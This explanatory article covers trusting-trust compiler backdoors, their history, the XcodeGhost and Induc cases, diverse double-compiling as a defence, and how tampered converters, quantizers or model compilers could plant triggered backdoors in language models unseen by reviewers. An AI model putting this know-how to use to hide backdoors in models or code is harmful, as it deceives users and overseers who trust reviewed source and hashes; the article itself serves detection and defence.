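# Trusting-trust compiler attacks, diverse double-compiling and tampered machine-learning toolchains

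## What happens between reviewed source code and a running AI model?

A trusting-trust attack hides tampering in the executable of a build tool, such as a compiler. The tampering copies itself into later versions of the tool but does not appear in the source code, so reading the source code does not reveal it. Security researchers have known of the problem since the 1970s. The best-known test for it, diverse double-compiling, dates from the 2000s. A tester uses an unrelated compiler to help rebuild the suspect one, then compares the result with the suspect bit for bit. AI developers also depend on build tools. Before anyone uses a language model, one piece of software trains it, and others usually convert its files, shrink them and translate them into code for a particular chip. Whether a tampered tool in this process could alter a model unnoticed is a newer and much less settled question.

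### Source code, executables and compilers

Source code is the text of a program as a programmer writes it, in a language such as C or Rust. A processor can only run machine code, a series of numbers that stand for elementary steps such as adding two values or jumping to another instruction. A compiler translates source code into an executable, which is a file of machine code that is ready to run. People who review software almost always read the source code, since an executable of any size is close to unreadable, and trust that the executable does the same thing.

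A compiler is itself a program, so another compiler had to translate its source code. Developers often write a compiler in the language it compiles, because they know that language best and because every improvement to the compiler then benefits the compiler itself. This makes the process circular, because they already need an executable of the compiler to turn its source code into an executable.

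The Rust compiler is an example of this circle. According to the Rust Compiler Development Guide's *What Bootstrapping does*, the first Rust compiler was written in OCaml, an older language, and was abandoned long ago. Today the build script downloads a precompiled copy of the current beta release and uses it to compile the new source code. The resulting compiler then compiles the same source code again, and users install the compiler this second round produces. Developers can compile the source once more to check that the result stays the same.

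A person who builds Rust from source code still starts from an executable that somebody else made, using an earlier executable. This chain goes back years, and a reviewer who reads today's source code sees none of it. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, exploited this dependence when he built a compiler backdoor that remains after its source code is deleted.

### From training data to a user's answer

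A language model is a program that takes a text and computes which piece of text is likely to come next. Its behavior depends mostly on its weights, which are billions of numbers set by training rather than written by a person. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights. A reviewer can, in principle, check an ordinary executable against its source code instruction by instruction, but can't check weights this way because they have no source code in that sense, only the code, data and settings used to make them.

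Most companies publish little about this process. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an exception, a family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle released the models' training data, training code, logs and all the intermediate checkpoints. For a model like this, the path from data to answer is roughly as follows.

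| Step | Tool | What goes in | What comes out | What a reviewer usually looks at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing data | Cleaning scripts, and a tokenizer that cuts text into short pieces (tokens) | Web pages, academic papers, program code | Trillions of tokens | The scripts and samples of the data |
| Training | Framework, such as PyTorch: the software in which researchers define and train a model | Tokens, training code, settings | Checkpoints | Training code, settings, logs |
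| Arithmetic, in training and in use | Kernel library: low-level routines, such as matrix multiplication, that run on an AI chip | Blocks of numbers | Blocks of numbers | Speed, seldom anything else |
| Converting | Converter | A checkpoint in the training software's format | The same weights in a format that other software can load | Whether the model loads and scores as before |
| Quantizing | Quantizer: stores each weight with fewer bits | Weights of, say, 16 bits each | Weights of, say, 4 bits each | Benchmark scores |
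| Compiling | Model compiler: turns a trained model into optimised code for one kind of chip | The model's structure and weights | Machine code | Speed and a sample of outputs |
| Answering | Serving software, such as vLLM | A user's text | An answer | The answers |

Training takes up most of the time. The model predicts the next token, and the framework calculates how much each weight contributed to the error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Ettinger and colleagues trained the larger model on about 5.5 trillion tokens in batches of 8 million, so the first stage alone made well over 600,000 of these adjustments. The team then did two parallel runs on 100 billion tokens each and merged their weights. Next, they trained the model on long documents, worked examples, and pairs of better and worse answers, followed by a stage that rewarded correct answers.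 The whole process took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 NVIDIA H100 chips, which comes to $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. Few reviewers could repeat that, so in practice they read the code and sample the data.

The source code that reviewers read is very different from the code the chip executes. A matrix multiplication is one short line in the training code, which PyTorch passes to a kernel library. On NVIDIA's chips this is commonly cuBLAS, which NVIDIA distributes without source code. To train Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues also used special kernels for attention, the operation that relates each token to the ones before it. They used PyTorch's built-in compiler too, which generates new code when training begins, so a model compiler was involved long before the model was finished.

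Ai2's training software also includes a converter that rewrites checkpoints for Hugging Face's widely used Transformers library. A correct conversion changes the names and layout of the weights but not their values.

A quantizer does change the values, storing each weight in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks a model with 7 billion weights from 14 gigabytes to about 3.5, which matters to people who run models on their own machines. Nextcloud, a German maker of file-sharing and office software, bundles the smaller Olmo 3 with its assistant so that employees can, for example, get an email thread summarized on hardware their employer controls. In Ai2's *How Olmo 3 earned the highest ethical rating from Nextcloud*, the Nextcloud engineer Marcel Klehr says that the company does not want to assume its users have even 16 gigabytes of graphics memory to spare. Quantizing the model to make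 it fit changes nearly every weight, so a line-by-line comparison with the published file is of little use, and people rely on benchmark scores instead.

The model compiler rewrites the model's calculation. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a front end, which turns the model into a graph of operations and merges some of them, and a back end, which produces machine code for each operation and tunes it to the chip. In the paper's toy example, the compiler replaces ((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1.0 with 0.1x + 0.2, which is mathematically equal and takes fewer steps.

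Nextcloud gave Olmo 3 its top rating for ethical AI, which requires open-source software for training and running the model, weights that users can host themselves, and public training data. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on a Swiss family of open models, describes a similar release that includes the training and evaluation code, the datasets, and a checkpoint for each stage of post-training, so that outsiders can retrace how the model was made. Most models fall far short of either standard. But Nextcloud's rating has no requirement about the executables of the compilers and kernel libraries that ran during training, so a reviewer could apply it in full without examining any of them.

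*ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) maps the same path and marks 24 points at which a defender could look for tampering. They include the raw data, the trained weights, the quantized weights, the compiler's source code, the machine code it produces, the operating system and the chip. Almost all the defences the paper examines either work at the level of training, architecture and weights or test the model's behaviour from outside. Clifford and colleagues acknowledge that 24 points are too few, because the map omits compilation during training.

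### Backdoors, triggers and hashes

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a program or a model, and a trigger is the input that sets it off. In a login program, the trigger might be a secret password that opens every account. In a language model, it might be an odd phrase that makes the model recommend insecure code, while every other prompt gets a normal answer. Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a backdoor, because a tester would have to happen to try the trigger.

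According to Chen and colleagues, attackers mostly plant backdoors in models by poisoning the training data, interfering with the training process or adding a malicious component to the architecture. A reviewer has a chance of finding traces of these attacks in the code and data. If a converter or model compiler adds the backdoor afterwards, the data contain no trace of it.

Publishers often post a cryptographic hash beside each file. A hash function such as SHA-256 reduces a file of any size to a short string, in this case 256 bits long. Changing even one bit of the file produces a very different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. Someone who downloads the Olmo 3 weights and gets the matching hash can be confident only that they have exactly the bytes the publisher hashed.

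A matching hash is no evidence of how the file was produced. Suppose a tampered converter alters a few weights on the publisher's own machine, and the publisher, unaware, then computes the hash and posts it. Every download will match. A digital signature adds proof that the file came from someone with the publisher's secret key, but it has the same limit. As Clifford and colleagues write, "you have to trust their whole supply chain too".

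A hash would be stronger evidence against tampering if a second party built the file independently, with different tools, and got the same hash. Compiler developers can sometimes arrange this. With AI models, even untampered tools often produce numbers that differ in the last digits because of how chips do arithmetic, so the hashes don't match.

### Rounding and the order of additions

Models generally keep their numbers in floating point, a format with a limited number of significant digits and a separate exponent for the scale. The common 32-bit version has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the digits, which is enough for about seven decimal digits. Around 100 million, the numbers that this format can hold lie 8 apart. There is no room for 100,000,001, so the chip rounds it back to 100,000,000. Hence:

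(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

Both lines use the same numbers in a different order, and each step is correct under the standard for floating-point arithmetic. Ai2 trained Olmo 3 in bfloat16, an even less precise 16-bit format in which 256 + 1 gives 256, although chips generally keep running totals in 32 bits to limit rounding errors.

The example is extreme, but the effect is common. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a short program adds eight numbers, four of them the negatives of the other four, in 10,000 random orders. The true sum is zero, but the program produced 102 different results, all tiny. A single step inside a language model may add thousands of numbers.

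Optimised code often changes the order of additions because most of a chip's thousands of arithmetic units would otherwise sit idle. NVIDIA illustrates this with a sum of four products. One routine adds them one after another. Another adds them in two pairs, which can be done in parallel, and then adds the subtotals. Both routines follow the floating-point standard at every step, but their results can differ.

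Compilers for ordinary software regroup additions less freely than AI tools do. *When SIMD Fails* describes a compiler that rewrote a simple loop of additions into eight running subtotals. This regrouping is harmless for whole numbers but can change a floating-point result, so such compilers normally leave floating-point sums alone unless the programmer permits the change. Kernel libraries and model compilers are built for speed and routinely regroup sums, and the grouping can vary with the chip, the software version or the number of requests a server is handling. PyTorch's documentation page *Numerical accuracy* (2021) offers no guarantee of bitwise identical results for mathematically identical calculations.

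A reviewer therefore cannot tell from a small numerical difference alone whether tampering has occurred. Several of the tools used between the training data and the model's answer rewrite the model's numbers or the code that processes them, and reviewers don't usually examine those tools' executables. Which of these tools could change a model without leaving a trace in the reviewed code or data?

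## How does a compiler backdoor survive when its source code is deleted?

The oldest known way to change a program without leaving a trace in its source code is to tamper with the compiler. Ken Thompson explained how in his Turing Award lecture in October 1983, published as *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984). He began with two harmless programming tricks and then combined them.

### A program that prints itself

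The first trick is an old student exercise: write a program that prints its own source code. The obvious attempt never ends. To print a text, a program has to contain it. But here the text includes the print instruction, so the program needs a copy of itself inside itself, then another copy inside that one. The solution is to store the text once and use it twice. The same idea works in English:

> Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

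Following this instruction produces the same line, because the first copy of the quoted words becomes the new instruction and the second becomes the new quotation. Programmers call a program that prints its own source code a quine. *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (Cox, 2023) describes the usual recipe, in which the program stores its text in a string, with a placeholder where the string itself belongs, then prints the string with a copy of itself in place of the placeholder.

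Thompson needed two properties of self-reproducing programs. Another program can easily write them, and they can carry any amount of extra material, which gets copied along with the rest. In Thompson's attack, that material is the backdoor. Similarly, the English line still works if you add "and then lock the door" before the colon in both halves, and every later copy will include the extra words.

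### A number that only the executable contains

C programmers write \n in a piece of text to start a new line. The compiler replaces those two characters with the number that stands for a new line, which is 10 in the common ASCII code. The compiler's source code doesn't contain that number. In Thompson's simplified version, the relevant lines amount to "if an n follows a backslash, use the value of \n". This seemingly circular definition works because the executable that translates the line already contains the number and puts it into the new executable, which will do the same for the next one.

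Somebody must have typed the number once, and Thompson shows how with \v, which stands for a vertical tab. If a developer starts by adding the circular line for \v, the existing compiler rejects it because it has no value for \v yet. So the developer types the number 11 instead, compiles the source code and installs the result as the official compiler. This compiler accepts the circular line, so the developer can replace the 11 with it. The number then appears nowhere in the source code, but every later compiler has it. Thompson called this as close to a "learning" program as he had seen.

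The practice is legitimate, but it means that the source code of a compiler that compiles itself may not fully describe the compiler.

### Two additions to the compiler

Thompson then used the same method to put a backdoor into the compiler's executable. He made two additions to the source code of the C compiler. The first recognises the source code of login, the Unix program that checks a user's password. The compiler then produces a version of login that accepts either the correct password or a fixed one known to Thompson, so that he could log in as any user.

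This addition would not have lasted long by itself, because anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed it and could have removed it by deleting it and recompiling. The second addition recognises the compiler's source code and inserts both additions into it, using the self-printing trick to produce their text. Thompson compiled the modified source code once, installed the executable and then removed the additions from the source code.

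For decades few people saw the program. At a Linux conference in March 2023, Thompson said that he still had the code and that nobody had ever asked him for it. Russ Cox, a developer of the Go programming language, watched a video of the talk and asked him for it. The attack consists of 99 lines of C and a 20-line script that prepares the self-copying part. The files date from June 1975, and Cox ran them in a simulator of the Sixth Edition of Unix, which dates from the same period.

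The hidden routine works on plain text, although Cox had expected it to search the compiler's internal representation of a program. As the compiler reads a source file line by line, the routine compares each line with a few target lines and adds text to the end of any that match. This changes only the copy in memory, so the file on disk stays clean. The compiler has an option to print the source text after this first stage of processing, which would reveal the added text to a curious user, so Thompson made the routine do nothing when that option is on.

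Cox also wrote a modern equivalent for the Go compiler. It makes a program that should print "hello, world" print "backdoored!" instead. The backdoor survived when he deleted his changes from the source code and rebuilt the compiler.

### One infection, build by build

Cox's run of the original code shows what an auditor could see at each point.

| Build | Source code | Compiler that translates it | Result | What an auditor finds |
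|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clean compiler | Clean | Clean compiler, 10,724 bytes | Nothing, correctly |
| 2 | Compiler with the additions | Clean | Tampered compiler, 12,918 bytes | The additions, for as long as this source file exists |
| 3 | Clean compiler | Result of build 2 | Tampered compiler, 12,918 bytes | Clean source code, and an executable that differs from build 2 in six bytes |
| 4 | Clean compiler | Result of build 3 | Tampered compiler, 12,918 bytes | Clean source code, and an executable identical to build 3 |
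| 5 | Clean login program | Tampered compiler | Login program with a second password | Clean source code for both login and the compiler |

The six bytes in build 3 arose only because the executable contains the name of its source file, and Cox had saved the modified source code under a different name. After build 5, he logged in as the administrator with the secret password, even though the source code of both programs on the system was clean.

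Build 4 passes the extra round of compiling that many compiler developers rely on as a check, and that Rust's developers can also run. Wheeler (2009) points out in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that this check finds many accidental errors, but a maliciously altered compiler can pass it. Thompson's compiler passes because it reproduces the backdoor exactly.

The tampered compiler is 12,918 bytes, about a fifth (2,194 bytes) larger than the clean one. An auditor can notice the difference only by comparing it with a clean executable. A machine with no other C compiler has nothing to compare it with, and every rebuild produces another compiler of 12,918 bytes.

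Reading the executable's machine code would be slow, but it could reveal the backdoor, which has to be there somewhere. According to Wheeler, Thompson's demonstration also interfered with the disassembler, the tool that displays machine code in readable form. The files that Cox published contain no code that does this. Thompson said in the lecture that he could equally have chosen an assembler, a loader or processor microcode, and that tampering is harder to detect at lower levels.

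### The Air Force report

Thompson got the idea from a report whose title he couldn't remember. In the printed lecture, he cites it as an "unknown Air Force document" and asks readers to help identify it. Two US Air Force officers, Paul Karger and Roger Schell, had written the report after testing the security of Multics, an operating system that many people could use at once.

An attacker who alters only a program's machine code leaves its source code clean, but recompiling the program removes the backdoor. A customer could therefore guard against such backdoors by asking for the source code and rebuilding the whole system. Karger and Schell (1974), in *Multics Security Evaluation Vulnerability Analysis*, explained how an attacker could defeat this precaution. Multics used a PL/1 compiler, itself written in PL/1, to compile most of its privileged core. A backdoor in the compiler could insert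 further backdoors into the core during a rebuild and reinsert itself whenever someone recompiled the compiler. Karger and Schell estimated that this attack would cost perhaps five times as much as the others in their report, but said a foreign agent would think little of paying several hundred times as much.

Karger and Schell's 1974 report described the compiler attack only as a possibility, but they did plant a simpler, disarmed backdoor in the development copy of Multics at MIT. *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002) recounts that the manufacturer, Honeywell, then shipped it to the Pentagon. The 1974 report hinted at the backdoor, but nobody found it until about a year after publication, when an audit at a General Motors site turned up an odd error response. Karger and Schell sent Thompson a copy of their report, and he corrected the citation in a later reprint.

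### What happened at Bell Labs

Thompson tried his compiler on colleagues in the Programmer's Workbench (PWB) group at Bell Labs, which made Unix tools for other programmers and regularly collected new software from Thompson's research group. John Mashey, a member of the PWB group, explains in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John Mashey* (2018) why the group was such an easy victim. Dennis Ritchie, who wrote the C compiler, would add a feature to the language and then rewrite parts of the compiler to use it. The group's old compiler could not translate the new source code, so the group had to take the executable as well. It would have been safe if it could have built the new compiler with its old one.

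The people involved remember the discovery differently. In *Thompson trojan put into practice*, a message to a mailing list on Unix history, Thompson (2021) wrote that the PWB group recompiled the compiler and it grew by one byte, then by another byte the next time. He wrote that the extra byte "was my bug", and that the group experimented until they broke the self-copying part. He was unsure whether they ever realised what it was.

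Mashey's account is much older. Plotnick (1983), in *Need trojan horse info*, reposted messages that Ritchie and Mashey had written in November 1982, before the lecture. Mashey wrote that the group noticed a name in the executable's list of functions that never appeared in the source code, and that they found it only because Thompson had been too lazy to hide it. In the 2018 interview, he says that an officemate probably spotted the name, and that he then went onto Thompson's machine and found the code. Ritchie wrote instead that the backdoor lasted several months, until someone copied a clean executable from another system.

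These accounts are compatible. Linderman (2021), replying to Thompson, recalled that a colleague, Larry Wehr, had listed the names in the compiler, possibly because of the extra byte. If so, the growth made the group suspicious, the unexplained name showed them where to look, and a clean copy ended the infection. Mashey's claim that they understood what they had found deserves more weight than Thompson's doubt, because Mashey was describing his own discovery and wrote about it only seven years after it happened. Wheeler wrote in his dissertation that nobody had ever detected the attack. He has since corrected this on his web page, *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, though he accepts only that the group noticed the growth and broke the mechanism.

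The story about the byte can't be exactly right either. According to Cox, the bug added a zero byte to a stored string at every rebuild, but Unix at the time rounded executable sizes up to an even number. So the compiler must have grown by two bytes at every second rebuild. The surviving code doesn't have the bug, so there is no way to check this.

There is also a rumour that the backdoor escaped from Bell Labs to BBN, a research company, where someone used it to log in as "kt". Thompson denies it, and Cox adds that the details don't fit because the secret password works only for an existing account. In 1982 Ritchie promised that no distributed version of Unix had ever contained the backdoor, although the National Security Agency was acquiring Unix at about that time and there had been "considerable temptation".

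### Why a change in the source code can break the attack

Wheeler separates a trusting-trust attack into triggers and payloads. In a compiler, the trigger is source code that sets off the tampering, and the payload is the code that does the harm. An attacker needs at least two triggers, one for a valuable target such as the login program and one for the compiler itself. The attack also depends on nobody noticing it.

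The attack is fragile, however, because developers keep changing their source code. After a change, a trigger may no longer match its target, or may go off in the wrong program, where the odd result could expose the attacker. A payload may no longer fit the code around it. If every trigger for the compiler fails in the same build, the new compiler is clean, and so are later versions built with it.

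Thompson's code identifies login by one exact line of source text and the compiler by three, in a fixed order, so a small edit could have stopped it from working. If a developer had changed the first of the three compiler lines, perhaps just by renaming a variable, the tampered compiler would have treated its own source code like any other program and produced a clean successor. A change to the third line alone could have exposed the backdoor. The compiler would have inserted a call to the hidden routine but left out the routine, and the build would probably have stopped with an error that named it. Cox found that the code could not have copied itself on the previous edition of Unix, released in June 1974, because the compiler processed a slightly different set of files at that stage.

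Wheeler explains that an attacker can compensate by using many narrow triggers and several payloads. If one stops working, others may still copy the backdoor or give the attacker another way into the developers' machines to install an updated version. A malfunction may not expose the attack, because programmers often mistake strange behaviour for an ordinary compiler bug and work around it. But more triggers make the attack easier to discover, so a careful attacker has to limit them and would probably reserve the attack for important compilers.

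This is Wheeler's reasoning, not a measurement, and there are few cases to test it against. The one well-documented infection ended within months because of a mistake the attacker could easily have caught by rebuilding the compiler twice and comparing the sizes. Wheeler warns against expecting the next attacker to be so careless. Fragility limits how long an unattended backdoor is likely to last, but it gives much less protection against an attacker who can return to repair it.

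### XcodeGhost and Induc

Security companies have used the phrase "compiler malware" for several real attacks. In most of them, as with Thompson's login program, the finished program contains malicious code that is absent from the victim's source code. In a trusting-trust attack, the tampering must also reappear when somebody rebuilds the compromised tool from clean source code.

XcodeGhost, discovered in September 2015, does not pass this test. Xcode is Apple's software for building iPhone and Mac apps. The installer was nearly 3 gigabytes, and downloads from Apple could be very slow in China, so some developers got it from a file-sharing service instead. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Novel Malware XcodeGhost Modifies Xcode, Infects Apple iOS Apps*, every copy of versions 6.1 to 6.4 on that service contained an extra file in a folder where Xcode looks for standard system code. Xcode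 built this file into the developers' apps, which then sent details about the user's device to the attacker's servers.

Apple's reviewers let infected apps into the App Store. Palo Alto Networks' *More Details on the XcodeGhost Malware and Affected iOS Apps* reports more than 39, including the messaging app WeChat, and Wheeler cites a later estimate of over 4,000 by the security company FireEye. But checking Xcode's digital signature revealed the extra files. They also could not get into new genuine versions of Xcode, which Apple built on its own machines, so the infection lasted only as long as developers used the counterfeit tool. iMore's *XCodeGhost malware* reports that Apple removed the apps it knew of and worked with the developers to rebuild them with the genuine version.

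A closer example is Induc, a 2009 virus that attacked Delphi, a programming environment for Windows. F-Secure's *0wn1ng Delphi* (2009) describes how the virus looked for versions 4 to 7 of Delphi on a computer and wrote its code into the source file of a standard library. It then compiled the library, using Delphi's own compiler according to Trend Micro, and deleted the altered source file. Every program the developer built afterwards contained the virus. When another Delphi developer ran one of those programs, the virus altered the library on that machine too.

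Induc spread widely before anyone noticed. It did no damage beyond copying itself, which kept it hidden for several months, according to Doctor Web's *Win32.Induc infects Delphi IDE* (2009). eWeek's *Security researchers find virus targeting Delphi programs* reports that the security company Sophos had received more than 3,000 different infected programs by 19 August 2009. When a Delphi developer writing for EurekaLog (2009) sent a sample to two antivirus companies, one of them, Symantec, replied that the file contained no malicious code.

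Induc reproduced through clean source code to the extent that a developer could read every line of a program, find nothing wrong, recompile it and get the virus again. Wheeler writes in his dissertation that Induc modified the compiler, but the reports by F-Secure and Trend Micro show that it altered a library and left the compiler's executable alone. It copied itself when an infected program ran, not when somebody rebuilt the compiler. Rebuilding the library from its original source code with the same compiler would have produced a clean library, whereas rebuilding Thompson's compiler from clean source code with itself reproduces the backdoor. Induc also kept a clean copy of the library as a backup.

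The only malicious case that fits the definition is an anecdote. Wheeler's website quotes a programmer, Mike Stute, who spent days removing unwanted messages from a program before he traced them to the compiler. A former graduate student had altered the compiler to reinfect itself when recompiled and to add a secret password to login. The story closely matches Thompson's lecture, and Wheeler offers no independent confirmation.

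Cox thinks attackers have little need for Thompson's method, because there are far easier ways to tamper with software that people download and run without checking. Wheeler answers that defenders have known ways to find the easier attacks. A reviewer can read malicious source code, and a rebuild can expose a swapped executable. Neither works against a trusting-trust attack, so the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that none exist. Cox says almost nobody checks whether the executables people install match their source code, even when that source code is public.

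## How does diverse double-compiling detect a tampered compiler?

Recompiling a suspect compiler with itself proves little, because a tampered compiler can insert the same tampering into the new copy. In 1998 the programmer Henry Spencer proposed using a second, unrelated compiler, in a post of a few sentences inspired by a 1970 exercise for finding compiler bugs. Spencer never pursued the idea and, according to Wheeler's website, eventually forgot about it. Wheeler worked it out in detail, named it diverse double-compiling (DDC) and published it in a 2005 conference paper and his 2009 dissertation.

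Others had already suggested cleaning a compiler by compiling its source code with a different one. According to Wheeler's dissertation, none of them noticed that the cleaned compiler could come out bit-for-bit identical to the original. This matters in practice because any computer can quickly check whether two files contain the same bytes, while no program can decide for every pair of executables whether they behave alike.

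### Two compilations and a comparison

In Wheeler's notation, c stands for a compiler's executable and s for source code.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| cA | The suspect compiler's executable |
| sA | The source code that cA supposedly came from |
| cP | The parent: the executable that supposedly translated sA into cA |
| sP | The parent's source code |
| cT | The trusted compiler, unrelated to the others |
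| stage1, stage2 | The executables that the test produces |

The expression compile(s, c) means the executable that results when compiler c translates source code s. The tester takes three steps:

1. Compile the parent's source code with the trusted compiler: stage1 = compile(sP, cT).
2. Compile the suspect's source code with the result: stage2 = compile(sA, stage1).
3. Check whether stage2 = cA, bit for bit.

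Neither the suspect, cA, nor the parent's executable runs during this procedure. The tester only reads cA's bytes in the final comparison, so tampering hidden in cA can't copy itself into stage2.

Often sP and sA are the same source code, as with the Rust compiler that users install. Spencer's idea covered only this case. Wheeler's dissertation extends it to parent compilers with different source code, such as an older version of the same compiler. The dissertation also covers loops, such as a Java compiler written in C and a C compiler written in Java that build each other.

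### Why different compilers can lead to the same bytes

DDC relies on two honest translations of a program behaving the same way. Wheeler finds it especially hard to convince people that DDC does not require two honest compilers to produce the same executable from the same source code, which they almost never do. If two C compilers translate a program that adds 2 and 2, the executables will contain different machine code, but both will print 4. The same applies to a compiler, which is a program whose output is an executable.

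For example, the parent's source code might contain a rule that compiles doubling a number as adding it to itself, while the trusted compiler compiles doubling as multiplying by 2. Because the trusted compiler produces stage1, stage1 multiplies whenever it has to double a number while running. But when stage1 compiles a doubling in sA, it applies the parent's rule and puts an addition in stage2. The original parent applied the same rule when it produced cA, so cA has an addition in the same place. The trusted compiler's choice of instruction therefore affects how stage1 runs, but not the code it generates.

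The tester has to compile twice because the machine code from the first compilation still reflects how the trusted compiler generates code, so it would differ from the suspect compiler's machine code even if nobody had tampered with the suspect. The trusted compiler can even produce code for a different kind of processor. Wheeler considers this an advantage, since tampering designed for one processor may not work on another.

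### The regeneration check

Wheeler recommends a regeneration check before DDC. The tester repeats the process that supposedly produced the suspect, by compiling sA with cP, and checks whether the result is identical to cA. If sP and sA are the same, the tester can compile sA with cA instead.

A tampered compiler can pass this check, as the surviving version of Thompson's did when Cox ran it, but the check is useful as a control for DDC. If the original tools don't reproduce the original file, the tester is probably missing some detail of the original build, and DDC would fail for the same reason. Wheeler found that this happens often. The detail can be as small as the name of a source file, which caused the six-byte difference when Cox rebuilt Thompson's compiler.

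### Four cases

Suppose an auditor at Bell Labs in 1975 had an unrelated C compiler and the clean source code of the Unix C compiler. The table uses the sizes Cox measured for the clean compiler and Thompson's tampered version.

| Trusted compiler | Suspect | stage2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean, 10,724 bytes | Clean, 10,724 bytes | Match: the suspect passes, correctly |
| Clean | Tampered, 12,918 bytes | Clean, 10,724 bytes | Mismatch: the suspect fails, correctly |
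| Tampered in a different way | Tampered, 12,918 bytes | Clean, or with the trusted compiler's tampering | Mismatch: the suspect fails, correctly |
| Tampered in the same way | Tampered, 12,918 bytes | Tampered, 12,918 bytes | Match: the suspect passes, wrongly |

If the two compilers contain different tampering, the files being compared differ. Stage2 is clean unless the source code in the test triggers the trusted compiler's tampering, in which case stage2 may contain a backdoor, but a different one from the suspect's.

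A tampered suspect compiler can pass only if the trusted compiler has been tampered with in a way that has exactly the same effect on these two pieces of source code, or if the attacker can interfere with the test itself. A tampered trusted compiler can also make a clean suspect fail. The auditor would then know that something was wrong but might blame the wrong compiler.

### Three machine-checked proofs

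Wheeler also proved formally that the method works. He wrote his assumptions in first-order logic and used a program called prover9 to find the proofs. A separate program, ivy, checked every step, and ivy's own soundness has a computer-checked proof. Wheeler used a third, mace4, to confirm that the assumptions don't contradict each other, since anything can be proved from contradictory assumptions.

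The central proof shows that if stage2 equals cA, then cA corresponds to sA, meaning that it does what its source code says and nothing else. Apart from definitions, it needs two assumptions. The trusted compiler must translate sP accurately, and sP must describe a compiler that translates sA accurately. The argument is short:

- The trusted compiler translates sP accurately, so stage1 does what sP says.
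- stage1 therefore translates sA accurately, so stage2 does what sA says.
- If cA has the same bytes as stage2, it does what sA says too.

Nothing here depends on where cA really came from.

This result would be of little use if honest compilers usually failed the test, so Wheeler also proved that stage2 and cA are always equal under normal conditions. The proof needs nine assumptions, counting definitions. The main ones are that cA was produced by compiling sA with cP, that cP corresponds to sP, that the trusted compiler translates sP accurately, and that the parent is deterministic and portable when it compiles sA.

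A deterministic compiler always gives the same output for the same input. Some versions of the Java compiler javac were not deterministic, because the order of their output depended on where the computer stored data in memory. A portable compiler gives the same output whichever untampered compiler translated it. The C standard, for instance, only guarantees that an ordinary integer variable can hold 16-bit values, so a compiler that needs larger ones might work differently when translated by two different compilers, even if both translate it correctly.

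The trusted compiler doesn't have to be deterministic. The parent compiler doesn't have to be free of bugs either, because any bugs in sP will affect stage1 and cP in the same way.

Wheeler's remaining proof supports the assumption that cP corresponds to sP by showing that it holds if an earlier compiler, the grandparent, accurately translated sP into cP. He kept this proof separate because a compiler may have no grandparent, for example if a person translated the parent into machine code by hand.

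### What a match and a mismatch mean

The proofs show that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but the tester still needs reasons to believe the assumptions. The most important one is about the trusted compiler. Wheeler calls a compiler trusted if there is justified confidence that it contains nothing that would affect the DDC result. It can have many bugs, and even insert backdoors into other programs, as long as it translates sP accurately. The tester must also trust the computer that runs the test, the program that compares the files, and the way the files were obtained.

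Testers can rarely prove all this, so Wheeler describes a successful test as "not a mathematical proof, but more like a legal one". Repeating the test with other trusted compilers strengthens the evidence.

A match applies only to one executable and one version of the source code, so Wheeler advises testers to publish the hashes of both. A match also doesn't show that the compiler is harmless. In 2016, for example, it emerged that Microsoft's Visual Studio 2015 was quietly adding telemetry calls, which collect usage data, to the programs it compiled. If a compiler's source code contains a feature like that, the compiler will still match. DDC lets a reviewer look for such features in the source code instead of the machine code. To rule out malicious behaviour, the reviewer has to read the parent's source code as well.

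A mismatch shows only that at least one of the nine assumptions is false, not which one. The cause could be an attack or a missing build setting. Even a few unused bytes at the end of an untampered executable would cause a mismatch.

### Tiny C Compiler: two false alarms

Wheeler first tried DDC on version 0.9.22 of the Tiny C Compiler (tcc). He built version 0.9.20 with GCC, the standard C compiler on most Linux systems, and then used each version to build the next. He also used GCC as the trusted compiler. The experiment therefore tested the procedure more than it tested tcc, since a suitably tampered GCC could have put the same backdoor into both results.

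At first the files didn't match, and Wheeler traced this to two causes. One was a bug in how tcc handled negative numbers. On x86 processors, an instruction can store a constant in four bytes, or in one byte if the number is between −128 and 127. To decide whether one byte is enough, tcc cuts the number down to eight bits, expands it again and checks whether it has changed. Expanding a negative number correctly means copying its sign into the extra bits, but tcc left out this step when compiling its own source code. As a result, a tcc built by GCC wrote a three-byte instruction for the constant −36, while a tcc built by tcc wrote a six-byte instruction that did the same thing.

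The other cause was a single byte. When tcc stores a high-precision zero, it uses 10 bytes of a 12-byte space and never sets the other two. A tcc built by GCC happened to leave 201 in the last byte, while a tcc built by itself left a zero. No program ever reads that byte, but the difference made the comparison fail.

Wheeler changed the source code to avoid both problems, and the compiler and its library then matched exactly. The problems were false alarms in that nobody had tampered with tcc, but the bug with negative numbers was a real mismatch between the parent compiler's behavior and its source code. Wheeler tracked the bug down himself before discovering that the developers had already listed it in their to-do file.

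### Two Lisp compilers, one of them malicious

Since tcc contained no attack, a member of Wheeler's dissertation committee asked him to try DDC on a malicious compiler. Wheeler used two small compilers for a version of the Lisp programming language, one honest and one containing a trusting-trust attack, both written by the computer scientist Wolfgang Goerigk. Both compilers produce the same code for an ordinary program that calculates factorials, and both reproduce themselves from the honest source code. But when they compile a toy login program that returns "This is the correct login", the malicious compiler changes "correct" to "incorrect".

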